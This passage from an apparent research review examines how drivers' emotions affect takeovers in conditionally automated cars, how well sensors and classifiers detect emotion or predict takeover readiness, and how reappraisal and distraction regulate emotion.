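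The automation was only partial, though, so the drivers were supposed to watch the road throughout, and anger could affect their supervision before anything went wrong. A Level 3 driver who is watching a film isn't supervising, so anger has less to disrupt until the alarm sounds.

When taking over was optional, angry taxi drivers were more likely to switch the automation off. They then accelerated or braked harder and refused to give way to other road users. So if a car delays its takeover request because the driver is angry, the driver might take control anyway.

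A survey of 313 people, *Effect of situational factors known to elicit anger*, had broadly similar results. Participants read scenarios and rated how willing they would be to take over from a highly automated car. They were more willing when traffic conditions conflicted with the goal of the trip, as when someone in a hurry is stuck behind a slow vehicle. The researchers identified four subgroups, including people with generally high and generally low willingness. The ratings show what people expect to do, which may differ from what they would do in a car.

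### Stressed and emotionally unstable drivers

Acute stress overlaps with fear and anxiety, which the anger experiments leave out. It is probably also closer than anger to the state of a driver who has just had bad news about a parent. For a 2026 University of Nottingham thesis, *Acute stress and takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Liu tested 30 people under no stress, low stress and high stress. Their scores on a standard anxiety questionnaire confirmed that the three levels felt different.

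High stress made drivers worse at keeping their lane on both highways and urban roads. They also drove more conservatively on highways, but this effect was not clear on urban roads. Drivers may have been compensating for feeling less capable. If so, the overall effect on safety is hard to judge, because more caution could partly offset the poorer lane keeping, but slowing down too much on a highway is also dangerous.

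A driver's personality also matters. In *Differences in driver takeover performance and physiological responses in conditionally automated driving* (2024), 42 students took over after watching film clips that induced negative emotion, and a personality questionnaire measured their general emotional stability. According to a summary of the results in *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Hajian, Abedi and colleagues, 2025), the less stable students reacted more strongly to the clips. During takeovers, their cars also moved sideways faster and they turned the wheel further.

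This experiment compares drivers with different personalities, so it cannot show that changing a driver's mood would change how they take over. Drivers who score high on instability may also differ in other ways, such as confidence or driving experience. The results do suggest that the same sad film or phone call will disturb some drivers far more than others, so a car that responded to every sign of sadness in the same way would often respond wrongly.

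### The contradictory result in ViE-Take

*ViE-Take* contains more takeovers than any of the other experiments whose totals are clear, but they come from only 21 people, all aged 23 to 29. Each person completed three takeovers in each of four moods, for a total of 252. They sat in front of a 120-inch screen and chose clips from albums the researchers had prepared, including short social media videos and, for boredom, lectures on mathematical analysis. The request to take over came about 100 metres before an obstacle on a straight road. The car was travelling at 60 km/h, so drivers had six seconds before they would reach the obstacle.

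The clips produced the intended mood in 57 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the mood, according to people's own ratings afterwards. Takeover time, measured until the driver pressed a button on the wheel, averaged 1.66 seconds. Four raters judged the quality of each takeover, and the researchers combined their scores.

Raters gave the best scores to takeovers by drivers who felt pleasant and calm, and the worst to takeovers by drivers in unpleasant moods. Some of the takeovers in unpleasant moods ended in collisions. Short takeover times were also more common in pleasant moods, especially calm ones, where 42 per cent of takeovers were quick. Drivers in high-arousal moods more often said they had not been ready.

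In the measurements from the car, however, valence had a correlation of −0.24 with minimum time to collision, so the more pleasant the mood, the closer the driver tended to come to a collision. The researchers write that this result may reflect a positive influence of emotions on safety, although on its face it shows the reverse.

*EmoTake* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, had already interpreted such a result in the opposite way, concluding that "positive valence implies higher collision risks". It describes 312 takeovers by 26 people, but both papers report the same mean takeover time (1.66 seconds), standard deviation (0.44 seconds) and total clip length (294.31 minutes). They probably share much of their data, so they should not count as independent findings.

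Two explanations could reconcile the ratings with the correlation. People in unpleasant moods may have braked early and hard, as in Du and colleagues' explanation, which would lower their rating but preserve their distance. The analysts may also have excluded collisions from the calculation, as Du and colleagues did, which would make unpleasant moods look safer than they were.

The correlation, −0.24, is small. Its square is about 0.06, so valence accounts for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in how the takeovers rank. A correlation of that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance in 252 independent takeovers, but these came from 21 people who each did 12. Someone who always passes close to obstacles and usually feels cheerful would count 12 times towards a negative correlation. If the effect came entirely from differences between people, the relevant sample size would be 21, and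 a correlation of −0.24 could easily arise by chance.

Arousal had even weaker correlations with steering (−0.18) and braking (−0.15), meaning that more aroused drivers tended to steer and brake slightly less. *EmoTake* describes this as gentler steering. In the Virginia Tech experiment, less steering by angry drivers counted as riskier driving, while in the study of emotional instability, more steering counted as poor performance. Nobody can tell which interpretation is right without knowing the speed, the distance and when the driver started to turn.

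### When the takeover causes the emotion

Du and colleagues and the *ViE-Take* researchers both asked people about their mood only after the takeover. A student who has just narrowly missed a cyclist is likely to be shaken and may remember the film as more unpleasant than it was. The bad takeover would then have caused the low rating, but the data would look the same as if a bad mood had caused the bad takeover. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the event may have influenced the ratings.

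This concern is realistic because takeover requests appear to change drivers' emotions. Hajian and colleagues describe another experiment led by Du, with 102 students, in which shorter warnings were associated with higher arousal and more negative facial expressions. Drivers who get less warning also tend to drive less smoothly, so urgency could cause both negative emotion and poor takeovers, even if the emotion itself had no effect on the driving.

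Hajian and colleagues directly studied how people aged 65 or over respond emotionally to takeover requests. Eighteen participants were cognitively healthy, and five had mild cognitive impairment or very mild dementia. They sat in a full-size car inside a domed simulator in Toronto and received requests on straight and curved roads, at 50 and 100 km/h. Software estimated valence and arousal from video of their faces before and during each request.

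In the healthy group, arousal rose during requests in every condition except the easiest one, the straight road at low speed. In the impaired group, arousal fell on the low-speed curve and hardly changed on the high-speed curve, which was the hardest condition. The researchers suggest that these drivers may not have grasped how demanding the situation was. If so, a calm face during a takeover request could be a warning sign, and a car would be wrong to treat it as a sign of readiness.

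The analysis did not cover how well anyone drove, so it cannot show that low arousal led to worse takeovers. The statistics also make the findings look firmer than they are. The paper reports p-values below .001 for most changes within the impaired group, but with five people the test cannot produce a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 (2 ÷ 2⁵). The analysis must therefore have counted many moments from each person as separate observations. The researchers also point out that facial software may misread older faces because developers often train it on younger people.

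### Where the experiments agree and disagree

Five of the experiments give results for both the time and the quality of takeovers in different moods.

| Source | Comparison | Takeover time | Driving after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (2020) | Pleasant and unpleasant moods | No significant difference | Smoother in pleasant moods; no significant difference in time to collision |
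| Zieger and colleagues | Happy, angry and neutral | No significant difference | No significant differences in speed or peak forces |
| *Exploring the Influence of Driver Affective State and Auditory Display Urgency* | Angry and neutral | No difference | Faster driving and slower lane changes when angry |
| *Exploring driving anger-caused impairment of takeover performance among professional taxi drivers* | Angry and calm | Longer when angry | More lane deviation when angry |
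| *ViE-Take* | Four moods | Short times more common in pleasant moods | Better ratings in pleasant moods, but shorter time to collision |

Four of the five experiments found some difference in how people drove, as did two studies of stress and emotional instability. Emotion therefore probably affects takeover quality, but the findings agree only loosely. One experiment found an effect on jerk and others on speed or lane position, but none shows the same measure changing in the same way across several laboratories. Researchers also test many measures of quality but only one of takeover time, so a difference in quality is more likely to appear by chance.

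Studies conflict on whether emotions affect how quickly drivers take over. Most of the experiments found no delay, perhaps because an alarm signaled the takeover. Du and colleagues argue that drivers can respond to an alarm almost by reflex, and the students in their study already had their hands free and only had to look up from a tablet. Yet the angry taxi drivers were slower even when the automation asked them to take over. Their supervisory role might explain this difference in results, as might the number of people compared. The taxi study had 47 drivers, while 36 people took part at Virginia Tech and the angry and neutral groups of Zieger and colleagues totaled 32.

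An experiment can miss a delay that matters and report no significant difference. Suppose one compares 18 angry drivers with 18 neutral ones, and their takeover times have the same spread as in *ViE-Take*. The true delay would have to be about 0.4 seconds for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. At 100 km/h, a car travels 11 metres in that time.

In *Mental States and Machine*, which they describe as a pilot study, Lo, Chu and colleagues (2025) found no effect of anger, sadness, happiness, distraction or fatigue on takeovers by six students. The researchers played Holst for anger, Chopin for sadness and Bach for happiness, but did not check whether the music produced these emotions. They suggest that their warning display may have helped drivers stay aware in every state, but six people are too few to show that.

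Most of the evidence also comes from people in their early twenties, who respond differently from older drivers to both emotion and traffic. The taxi drivers are the main exception. Buyers of expensive Level 3 cars are probably much older than the students in Michigan or Virginia.

Films also differ in more than mood. A death scene has a story that people want to follow, unlike a screensaver of city views, so students who had to stop watching at the climax may have driven worse because they were still absorbed in the plot. Viewers are also upset for somebody else, and they know the film will end. Bad news about a driver's own parent is likely to cause stronger and longer-lasting distress, so the film experiments could understate the effect of such news.

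Simulators without motion probably distort the measures that emotion seems to affect most. A driver who cannot feel a lurch has less reason to brake gently, which may be why maximum jerk exceeded 100 m/s³ in the Michigan experiment. Drivers in a simulator also face no risk of injury. On a real road, fear of a crash might make an upset driver concentrate or add to the distress.

The experiments with known warning times mostly tested sudden hazards, four seconds away in Michigan and six in *ViE-Take*. A driver who reads bad news three minutes before a motorway exit faces a different task, because the car can give far more notice and there may be no obstacle to avoid. With more time to look around, an upset driver might take over about as well as anyone else but then drive badly for the next several miles.

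## Can a car tell what its driver feels or how well the driver will take over?

Sensors in a car can pick up signs of stress and strong emotion, but the software that interprets them often does much worse on drivers it has not recorded before. Du and colleagues assumed in 2020 that machine learning could already detect drivers' emotions accurately. Recent results for new drivers in simulators and parked cars range from about 50 to 88 per cent. A car could instead predict how well the driver will take over without identifying an emotion, though the evidence for that is also weaker than the main reported figures suggest.

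In an emotion detector, a sensor records a raw signal, such as video of the driver's face, and software reduces it to features, which are measurements such as how far the eyebrows have risen. A classifier uses these features to assign a category, such as "angry" or "stressed". Researchers train it on examples, each with a label, which is the category they treat as correct.

### What the sensors measure and what disturbs them

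Cameras are cheap and work without touching the driver. The webcam that Gu and colleagues used for EmoTake, their system for predicting takeovers, cost $28.70. Their software measured action units, which are movements of particular facial muscles, such as the ones that raise the inner eyebrows. Other programs pass the whole image of the face to a neural network.

Poor light, sunglasses, masks and a turned head all limit what a camera can see, and a Level 3 driver may spend much of the journey looking down at a phone. Ordinary glasses can hide the eyebrows or reflect light, and 20 of the 26 people in the EmoTake experiment wore them. The researchers adjusted the lighting, checked the footage by hand and removed noisy samples, which a carmaker could not do for its customers. Talking also causes problems because it moves many of the same muscles as smiling.

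A microphone records pitch, loudness and rhythm, and speech recognition can add the words. But the system has to separate the driver's voice from music, passengers and road noise, and it picks up nothing from a driver who reads bad news in silence.

Heart sensors measure how fast the heart beats and how much the interval between beats varies. A smartwatch does this by shining light into the skin and measuring how much comes back as blood pulses through. The result is ambiguous. *A multimodal driver monitoring benchmark dataset for driver modeling* (Dargahi Nobari and Bertram, 2024) lists heart rate as a measure of both emotion and mental workload. A camera can also estimate the pulse from slight changes in the colour of the face, but changing light and the driver's movements disturb these estimates, according to *PhysDrive* (2025), a dataset from real roads. Radar can replace the camera,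 but movement and rough roads affect it too.

Skin conductance is how easily a small electric current passes through the skin, and it rises when the sweat glands become active. People cannot control it consciously, which makes it attractive as a measure of arousal, but it doesn't show whether the arousal is pleasant. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that skin conductance responds similarly to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and workload. It also varies with temperature, humidity and the position of the electrodes. Dargahi Nobari and Bertram kept their laboratory at a constant 22°C, but a car parked in the sun may be far hotter and then cool quickly.

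How a person steers and uses the pedals can also reveal agitation, and the car already records this. But the driver doesn't steer or brake while the automation is driving, so a Level 3 car lacks this signal when it has to decide about a handover.

Readings can also drift during a journey. *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (2025) used the start of each drive as the driver's calm baseline. The classifier's stress estimates rose with time even during a stretch with no stressors, because it had partly learned to tell earlier readings from later ones. A car with this fault would classify more drivers as stressed towards the end of a long trip, when many handovers take place.

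### Where the labels come from

Researchers can label a recording with the emotion they tried to induce, the one the person reported, the one observers saw or the one an actor performed. These often differ. In *ViE-Take*, labelling recordings by the mood each film clip was meant to induce would have mislabelled 25 to 43 per cent of them, depending on the mood, so the researchers used people's own ratings instead. But people can misjudge their own emotions, as some mildly angry drivers did.

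A classifier can also learn to detect the effects of the method used to induce a state, rather than the state itself. *MultiMental-IAS* (Gül, Singh and Naik, 2026) induced stress by having people climb stairs before the drive, then playing stressful music and telling them to hurry. Climbing stairs raises heart rate whether or not anyone feels stressed, so a classifier trained on these recordings may partly detect exercise.

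The classifier could use a different shortcut to identify the researchers' "drowsy" drives, because nearly all of them took place at night and the other drives took place in daylight. When the researchers added data on light, snow and traffic to the driving data, the classifier's accuracy on new drivers rose from 41 to 54 per cent, though it had learned nothing more about the drivers themselves. They therefore left the added data out of their main results.

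### Familiar drivers and new ones

The choice of people for the test can change a result more than the choice of sensor. Gül and colleagues showed this by testing the same models in two ways. They recorded 23 people, including three of the researchers, in a driving simulator. Each person wore a headband that measured brain activity and pulse while a camera filmed the cabin. The models had to distinguish six states (normal, distracted, alert, stressed, relaxed and drowsy), so random guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

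Each recording usually lasted about five minutes. For the first test, the researchers trained the classifier on the first 70 per cent of each recording and tested it on the last 15 per cent. For the second, they tested it only on people whose recordings it had never used.

| Signals | Accuracy on familiar drivers | Accuracy on new drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity and pulse | 89.7% | 19.6% |
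| Cabin video | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| Speed, acceleration and turning | 52.1% | 40.8% |
| All of these, with body signals adjusted | 94.0% | 50.5% |

Brain activity and pulse had seemed to detect stress very well, but they were almost useless for drivers new to the classifier. The strength of the pulse signal depends on how the sensor touches the skin, which changes each time someone puts on the headband. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise a recording by its signal strength, and because each recording has only one label, it can give the right label without detecting stress.

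The adjustment in the last row removes this clue by subtracting the average from every ten-second stretch of the body signals. With the pulse alone, this cut accuracy on familiar drivers from 81 to 47 per cent but raised accuracy on new drivers from 16 to 31 per cent.

Even the best combination made many mistakes with new drivers. It detected 67 per cent of the stressed stretches, but only 51 per cent of the stretches it labelled as stressed were. Stress made up about a sixth of this dataset. If stress is rarer in everyday driving, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

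In 2018, researchers claimed 97 per cent accuracy for nine emotions, but such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing who was in the test. Randomly dividing recordings between training and testing puts the same people in both. *An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics* (2026) warns that this often inflates accuracy. The paper's own system, which reads tiny eye movements, scored 75.5 per cent on F1 in a test outside cars with 60 volunteers, each left out of the training in turn. F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

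Stress alone is apparently easier to detect than a range of states. Liu also tested on each person in turn after training on the others, and reached 88.0 per cent accuracy with 30 people using only pulse and skin conductance. The most informative features were variation in heart rate, average skin conductance and the slowly changing background level of skin conductance.

This is one of the best results for new drivers, and it comes from simulated Level 3 driving. But Liu compared the stressed readings with a baseline from automated driving without stress, so a car would probably have to record its driver on a calm trip first. Two of the three best features also come from skin conductance, which heat affects, so the classifier might do much worse in hot weather than in a laboratory.

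### Acted emotions in parked cars

Using vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, can avoid the need to train a classifier on drivers. *InCarEmo* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models on 3,600 short clips of 25 people speaking in parked cars. Each clip showed one of six states: neutral, happy, sad, angry, surprised or anxious.

Without training on the dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) classified 57.6 per cent of the clips correctly from video alone and 75.6 per cent when it also had the words. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the clips reached 82.3 per cent using video, voice and words, compared with 73.8 per cent from voice alone, 71.0 per cent from video alone and 41.7 per cent from words alone. Adding a microphone to a camera therefore improved accuracy considerably, at least with people who were talking.

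Emotions are much easier to recognize in these clips than in real drivers. The participants had training in performance and followed scripts, and experts had them repeat any clip in which the emotion did not match the label. A person who hides their distress, or who feels angry and worried at once, would not appear in such a dataset. No participant was in both the training and test groups, but a test group with a tenth of the 25 participants has only two or three people, so one unusually expressive person could change the score.

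GPT-4o had a further advantage because the researchers had used it to write the scripts. Part of its gain from reading the words may come from recognising the way it writes angry drivers' speech. Newer models would probably score higher, but their scores on this dataset would still measure how well they recognise acted emotions.

Voice models may not transfer easily between languages. When Yang and colleagues replaced the Chinese speech with synthetic English and retrained the model, accuracy from voice alone fell to 48.1 per cent. The synthetic speech may explain some of that fall, since they had to discard about 40 per cent of it as faulty.

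Tests on real roads are rarer and smaller. *PhysDrive* covers about 30 minutes and 16.5 km per driver, in light traffic, in congestion and on a harder route, but it concerns body signals rather than emotions. Gül and colleagues list AffectiveROAD, a ten-person dataset on stress in city traffic. Accuracy in traffic is probably lower than in simulators and parked cars because light, heat and vibration keep changing, but it is hard to estimate how much lower.

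### What a face can reveal

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research and argued that nobody can reliably infer an emotion from facial movements alone. Angry people often do not scowl, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes. How people express an emotion also varies with culture and situation. If they are right, a better camera could measure a driver's scowl more accurately, but the car still couldn't reliably tell from it whether the driver was angry.

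An experiment by van Elburg and colleagues came close to testing this directly in an automated car. They put 32 people in a moving simulator that drove itself round a bend and stopped sharply for a pedestrian. Participants turned a knob throughout to show how comfortable they felt, and their ratings fell significantly as the car cornered and braked. The researchers used software to look for fear and surprise in participants' faces during the most uncomfortable version of the drive.

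The researchers could analyse 24 faces, 15 of which showed no detectable reaction. Of the nine people who did react, the software classified eight as happy and four as surprised at some point, but fear was never the dominant expression. The researchers compared the results with the videos and found that the software had not missed any visible reactions, so the people had felt uncomfortable without looking afraid.

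Many participants said they enjoyed the experiment, so some of the smiles may have been genuine, and a real near miss might produce more visible fear. But an earlier simulator study that van Elburg and colleagues describe had a similar result. Software classified 31,180 images of passengers' faces in critical driving situations and labelled 94.3 per cent neutral, 4.4 per cent happy and none fearful.

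One reply to Barrett and colleagues is that a car can combine facial video with other signals. According to *Combining Facial Videos and Biosignals for Stress Estimation During Driving* (2026), earlier studies found that this improves the detection of drivers' stress. In the experiment by Gül and colleagues, adding adjusted body signals to the driving data raised accuracy on new drivers from 41 to 49 per cent, but also adding video raised it by only about one more point. Adding unadjusted body signals to the driving data lowered accuracy from 41 to 34 per cent, so more sensors help only if their signals mean roughly the same thing from one driver to the next.

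Context could also help, because a racing pulse just after hard braking probably has a different cause from one on an empty road. Van Elburg and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the comfort ratings and counted a prediction as correct if it fell within one or two points on a ten-point scale. It was right 55.5 per cent of the time using the passenger's skin conductance, 62.9 per cent using the car's acceleration and 65.1 per cent using both. However, every participant had been through the same few drives, so the network may just have learned which moments were unpleasant.

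Traffic data would not explain a driver's distress over a message from a hospital. The car would need access to the driver's phone to use that kind of context.

A third option is to compare drivers with their own past readings rather than other people's. In *Modeling human driver in takeover scenarios*, Dargahi Nobari (2025) trained a separate model for each person that also took the driving situation into account. The design draws on Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, which treats emotions as products of thought, social setting and bodily state rather than fixed responses. These models predicted drivers' states and reactions more accurately than a simpler model.

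Personal data might help, but the high scores for familiar drivers in the table probably exaggerate the benefit, because the training and test data came from the same recording, minutes apart, and the headband stayed in place. A car would have to recognise the same driver's stress weeks later, in different clothes and weather. It would also need labelled examples of that driver when upset, which few owners are likely to provide.

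### Groups of drivers that the software may misread

There are good reasons to expect detectors to make more errors for some groups, but little data on how many more. Van Elburg and colleagues excluded eight of their 32 participants, some for inconsistent ratings and others because the software could not read their faces reliably. They name glasses, looking down and skin tone among the causes of the unreliable readings. In a car, drivers whose faces the software could not read reliably would have no working detector, or one that was often wrong.

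Part of the problem comes from the training data. Yang and colleagues point out that most datasets on drivers' fatigue and distraction feature mainly Western participants, which is one reason they recorded their own in China. Hajian and colleagues gave a similar warning about older faces. Cultures also differ in how strongly people display an emotion, as experiments cited by van Elburg and colleagues found with Japanese and North American participants.

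Men and women may also respond differently to the same material. In *ViE-Take*, clips meant to make people happy and excited did so 85 per cent of the time for the women and 47 per cent for the men. The dataset therefore has more examples of excited women than of excited men, even though more men took part. A classifier trained on it could learn to treat a woman's face as weak evidence of excitement. The study had only nine women and 12 men, so the difference may reflect who happened to volunteer.

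### Predicting the takeover instead

Ultimately, the car must predict how well the driver will take over. Researchers can train a classifier to do this directly on recorded takeovers, using the sensor data from before each one, without estimating emotion. This avoids the problem of labelling feelings, since a simulator can time the driver's response exactly.

Accuracy means little here without a comparison. If 75 per cent of drivers are not ready, a program that always answers "not ready" is right 75 per cent of the time. The table shows the score such a program would get, where the sources give enough information to calculate it.

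| Source | What the model predicts | Accuracy | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Ready or not ready | 91.7% | 74.9% |
| Gu and colleagues | Short, medium or long reaction time | 88.6% | about 68% |
| Gu and colleagues | Quality on five levels | 81.7% | 48% |
| *ViE-Take* | Ready or not ready | 79.8% | – |
| *ViE-Take* | Short, medium or long reaction time | 65.1% | about 68% |
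| *ViE-Take* | Quality on five levels | 48.1% | – |

The figure of 68 per cent follows from how both papers define a "medium" reaction time, which is anything within one standard deviation of the average. Both report that reaction times follow a normal distribution, in which about 68 per cent of values fall within that range. If so, the best model in *ViE-Take* predicted reaction time slightly less well than a program that ignored the driver and always guessed "medium".

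EmoTake, which uses ten seconds of camera footage and data from the vehicle, did much better than its comparison on all three measures. Gu and colleagues tested it on people who were not in the training data. However, they describe the footage as the ten seconds before the takeover, which could mean before the driver pressed the button rather than before the request. If so, the camera would have filmed part of the reaction that the model was supposed to predict.

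The gap between the two sets of results is also puzzling, because the papers probably share much of their data. The gap is 12 percentage points for readiness, 23 for reaction time and 34 for quality. One difference is that EmoTake works from action units, whereas the models in *ViE-Take* use images of the face directly and have to learn from 252 takeovers which details matter. *ViE-Take* suggests that coding the expressions first might work better. Still, results that depend so much on how researchers process similar recordings may not hold in a new car with a different camera.

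Other researchers have used body signals, usually with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each built from a different random part of the data. One such model used body signals and data on the driving environment to predict drivers' own ratings of their takeovers, and was right 70 per cent of the time. Du and colleagues trained another on 828 takeovers, and it reached 84 per cent accuracy but an F1 score of only 64 per cent. Kim and Jo (2026) explain in *Towards Safer Automated Driving* that this model counted a takeover as bad only if it was extreme on at least one measure. Most takeovers were therefore counted as good, and a model can reach high accuracy on such data while missing many of the bad ones.

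The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) describes a simulator experiment in which 32 people played Tetris until they had to take over driving. A random forest again worked best. Skin conductance was the most useful signal, followed by heart rate, and predictions were most accurate when they used data from the last 11 seconds before the takeover. A car could collect that much data well before a planned motorway exit, but in a sudden emergency it would have to rely on what it had already recorded.

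Kim and Jo used no body sensors and tried to predict which drivers would need more than four seconds to take over, the point at which UN rules require a car to escalate its request. People took over after drinking water, texting or watching the traffic. The best model, again tested on each person after training on the others, was right in 77 per cent of 78 takeovers. Always predicting a takeover of less than four seconds would have been right in 68 per cent, so the gain was about nine points. The model caught 17 of the 25 slow takeovers and raised ten false alarms.

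Even this may be optimistic, because the researchers tried 21 versions of the model, removing one feature at a time, and chose the one that scored best on the same test whose results they report. The version with all 21 features reached 67 per cent, slightly worse than predicting that every driver would be quick. The researchers also left out 15 of their 46 participants because the eye tracker failed, so a car with similar equipment would often be unable to make a prediction.

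### What emotion adds to the prediction

Knowing what drivers are doing may be more useful than knowing how they feel. In Kim and Jo's model, the type of task accounted for 53 per cent of the total feature importance, far more than the time spent looking at the road or the driver's age. The model didn't measure current emotion, but it included questionnaire answers about whether people get angry at drivers who try to pass and whether red lights annoy them. Each answer accounted for about 4 per cent, and neither differed significantly between quick and slow drivers.

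EmoTake provides the best evidence that facial data helps predict how well a driver will take over. When Gu and colleagues removed the facial action units, accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points for readiness, 7.0 for reaction time and 4.5 for quality. On 312 takeovers, that is roughly 14 to 22 more mistakes. Removing the eye-movement data lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 3.9 points, so the facial data contributed somewhat more.

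But action units are facial movements, not emotions. They include blinking, which is also a sign of tiredness, and one participant who watched the boring clips said, "I could not stop blinking." They also show whether someone is talking or laughing at a film. The face could improve the prediction because it shows how sleepy or absorbed the driver is, even if emotion has no effect of its own.

*ViE-Take* concludes that emotions affect prediction, because its models were usually most accurate for happy, excited drivers. It suggests that such drivers are more expressive. Another explanation is that drivers in high-arousal moods mostly described themselves as not ready, which made the answer easy to guess. One model got 98 per cent of the readiness answers right for happy, excited drivers, but its F1 score for them was only 69 per cent.

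A better test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the driver's reported emotion, and compare the two versions on new drivers. Neither EmoTake nor *ViE-Take* includes this comparison. If reported emotion improved the prediction, the next step would be to repeat the test with the car's own estimates of emotion. An estimate based on the same video adds no information, so it could help only by making patterns easier to learn from a small dataset.

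Knowing the driver's emotion could still help a car choose a response. A driver who is predicted to take over slowly might be frightened, bored or engrossed in a game, and a calming prompt would suit only a frightened driver. Some kinds of help don't depend on why the driver is slow. The AAA Foundation also tested a display that put a flashing red box around the side mirror when another vehicle was about to enter the driver's blind spot. The test had only 12 participants, but they were less likely to collide with a second hazard during the takeover when they had this display.

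## How do reappraisal and distraction work, and what do they demand of a driver?

A distraction strategy moves attention away from the cause of an emotion, while reappraisal changes what that cause means to the person. Both have modest average effects in laboratory experiments. Reappraisal generally takes more mental effort, but a distraction strategy may be riskier at the wheel because it uses attention that the driver needs for the road. Automated driving frees most of that attention until the car issues a takeover request.

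### The process model

James Gross, a psychologist at Stanford University, set out the process model of emotion regulation in 1998. In this model, an emotion begins with a situation. The person attends to some part of it, judges how that part matters to them (appraisal), and then responds with feelings, behaviour and changes in the body, such as a faster pulse. A strategy for regulating emotion can act at any of these stages. Gross divides the situation stage into two, choosing a situation and changing the current one.

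| Where the strategy acts | Strategy | Example for a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a situation | Avoidance or approach | Leaving early to miss the rush hour |
| Changing the situation | Problem-solving | Letting a tailgater pass |
| Attention | Distraction strategy | Thinking about the weekend |
| Appraisal | Reappraisal | Deciding that the other driver made an honest mistake |
| Response | Suppression, slow breathing, relaxation | Keeping a straight face, or lengthening each breath |

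Delaying a handover would count as changing the situation. The driver might be just as upset, but would not have to drive yet.

A prompt usually comes late in this process because the software must first detect an emotion. Reappraisal can still help then, since an angry driver keeps paying attention to the offending car and judging its driver, and each new judgement can renew the anger.

McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, place these strategies within a longer sequence in which a person identifies a need to regulate an emotion, selects a strategy, carries it out and monitors whether it is working. An emotion-aware car could identify the need and select a strategy, and perhaps monitor the result. But only the driver can reappraise an event, so a prompt always leaves some of the work to them while they are upset.

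Gross acknowledges that the boundaries between these categories are blurred and that people can use several strategies at once. In *The structure of common emotion regulation strategies*, Naragon-Gainey, McMahon and Chacko (2017) combined 331 samples to see which of ten strategies, including distraction, reappraisal and suppression, tend to go together in the same people. None of the groupings they took from earlier theories fitted the data acceptably. This suggests that a designer should not assume two strategies are interchangeable just because they act at the same stage, although the analysis did not measure how well the strategies work.

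### How well the strategies work in experiments

In *Dealing with feeling*, Webb, Miles and Sheeran (2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of emotion regulation strategies. They expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. A positive *d* means the strategy changed the emotion in the intended direction.

| Strategy | Average effect (*d*) |
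|---|---|
| Taking another perspective | 0.45 |
| Reappraising the event | 0.36 |
| Suppressing outward signs of emotion | 0.32 |
| Distraction | 0.27 |
| Reappraising the emotional response | 0.23 |
| Suppressing the feeling itself | −0.04 |
| Suppressing thoughts of the event | −0.12 |
| Concentrating on the feeling or its cause | −0.26 |

If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means the average person who reappraised an event did better than about 64 per cent of the comparison group. The figure is about 61 per cent for distraction and would be 50 per cent if there were no effect, so reappraisal or distraction would leave many people about as upset as before.

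A strategy's measured effect also depends on the type of outcome. *Emotion Regulation*, a university textbook chapter, separates Webb and colleagues' results into feelings, behaviour and bodily measures. Strategies that change a person's thinking, such as reappraisal, improved feelings (*d* = 0.45) and behaviour (*d* = 0.55) but had no significant effect on bodily measures. A car that used the driver's pulse to check whether a reappraisal prompt had worked could therefore miss a real improvement.

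*Emotion regulation* (Gross, 2002) describes an experiment in which people watched a film of an arm amputation. Some were asked to hide their reactions (suppression), others were asked to think about the film in a way that made them feel nothing (reappraisal), and a third group simply watched. The suppression group looked less disgusted but felt just as much disgust, and their bodies became more aroused than those of the other groups. The reappraisal group showed and felt less disgust, with no extra arousal.

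Suppression also affected memory. In another experiment that Gross describes, people saw upsetting slides and received some information about each. Those who kept a still face later remembered less of the information than people who simply watched. Those who viewed the slides with a medical professional's detachment remembered as much as the people who simply watched.

A car that only told an angry driver to calm down might produce suppression. The driver would look calmer to a camera but feel as angry as before, and might take in less of what was happening. The participants in these experiments weren't driving, so the effect on attention to traffic is a guess.

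### Why people prefer distraction when emotion is intense

Reappraisal seemed almost effortless in the memory experiment, but Petter, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion Regulation, Fast or Slow*, describe it as more demanding than distraction. Timing may partly explain the difference. The people viewing slides knew beforehand how to think about them, whereas a driver who hears a prompt has already decided that the other motorist is an idiot and has to change that judgement while angry.

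In *Emotion-Regulation Choice* (2011), Gal Sheppes and colleagues tested which strategy people choose. Participants in their procedure practise both strategies, then choose one for each of a series of mild and intense stimuli. They tend to choose reappraisal for mild stimuli and distraction for intense ones. Petter and colleagues cite a review of 51 replications with a large average effect (a correlation of 0.61). All 51 took place in laboratories, and the pattern is less clear when people are in ordinary settings and can use any strategy.

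One explanation is that distraction acts early, before the emotion intensifies. It is also simple, because a thought about dinner, for example, is unrelated to the upsetting event and doesn't conflict with it. Reappraisal has to start from the event itself, so the person must find another interpretation and hold on to it while the original one competes for attention. According to Petter and colleagues, this can take a very long time when emotion is intense, or fail if no other interpretation is convincing. Intense emotion also leaves less mental capacity for reappraisal.

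Reappraisal can have lasting benefits. Petter and colleagues give the example of a difficult coworker. Thinking about something else may bring relief today, but a better understanding of the coworker's behaviour could also help when they are back tomorrow.

People do not necessarily choose the strategy that works best for them, but *Emotion regulation strategy usage in a quasi naturalistic context* (2023) reports that in laboratory studies distraction also becomes more effective as emotion grows stronger, while reappraisal works better when emotion is weaker. Petter and colleagues built a mathematical model that reproduces the pattern of choices, which shows that the explanation is coherent. However, the model rests on theoretical assumptions and does not measure anyone's effort.

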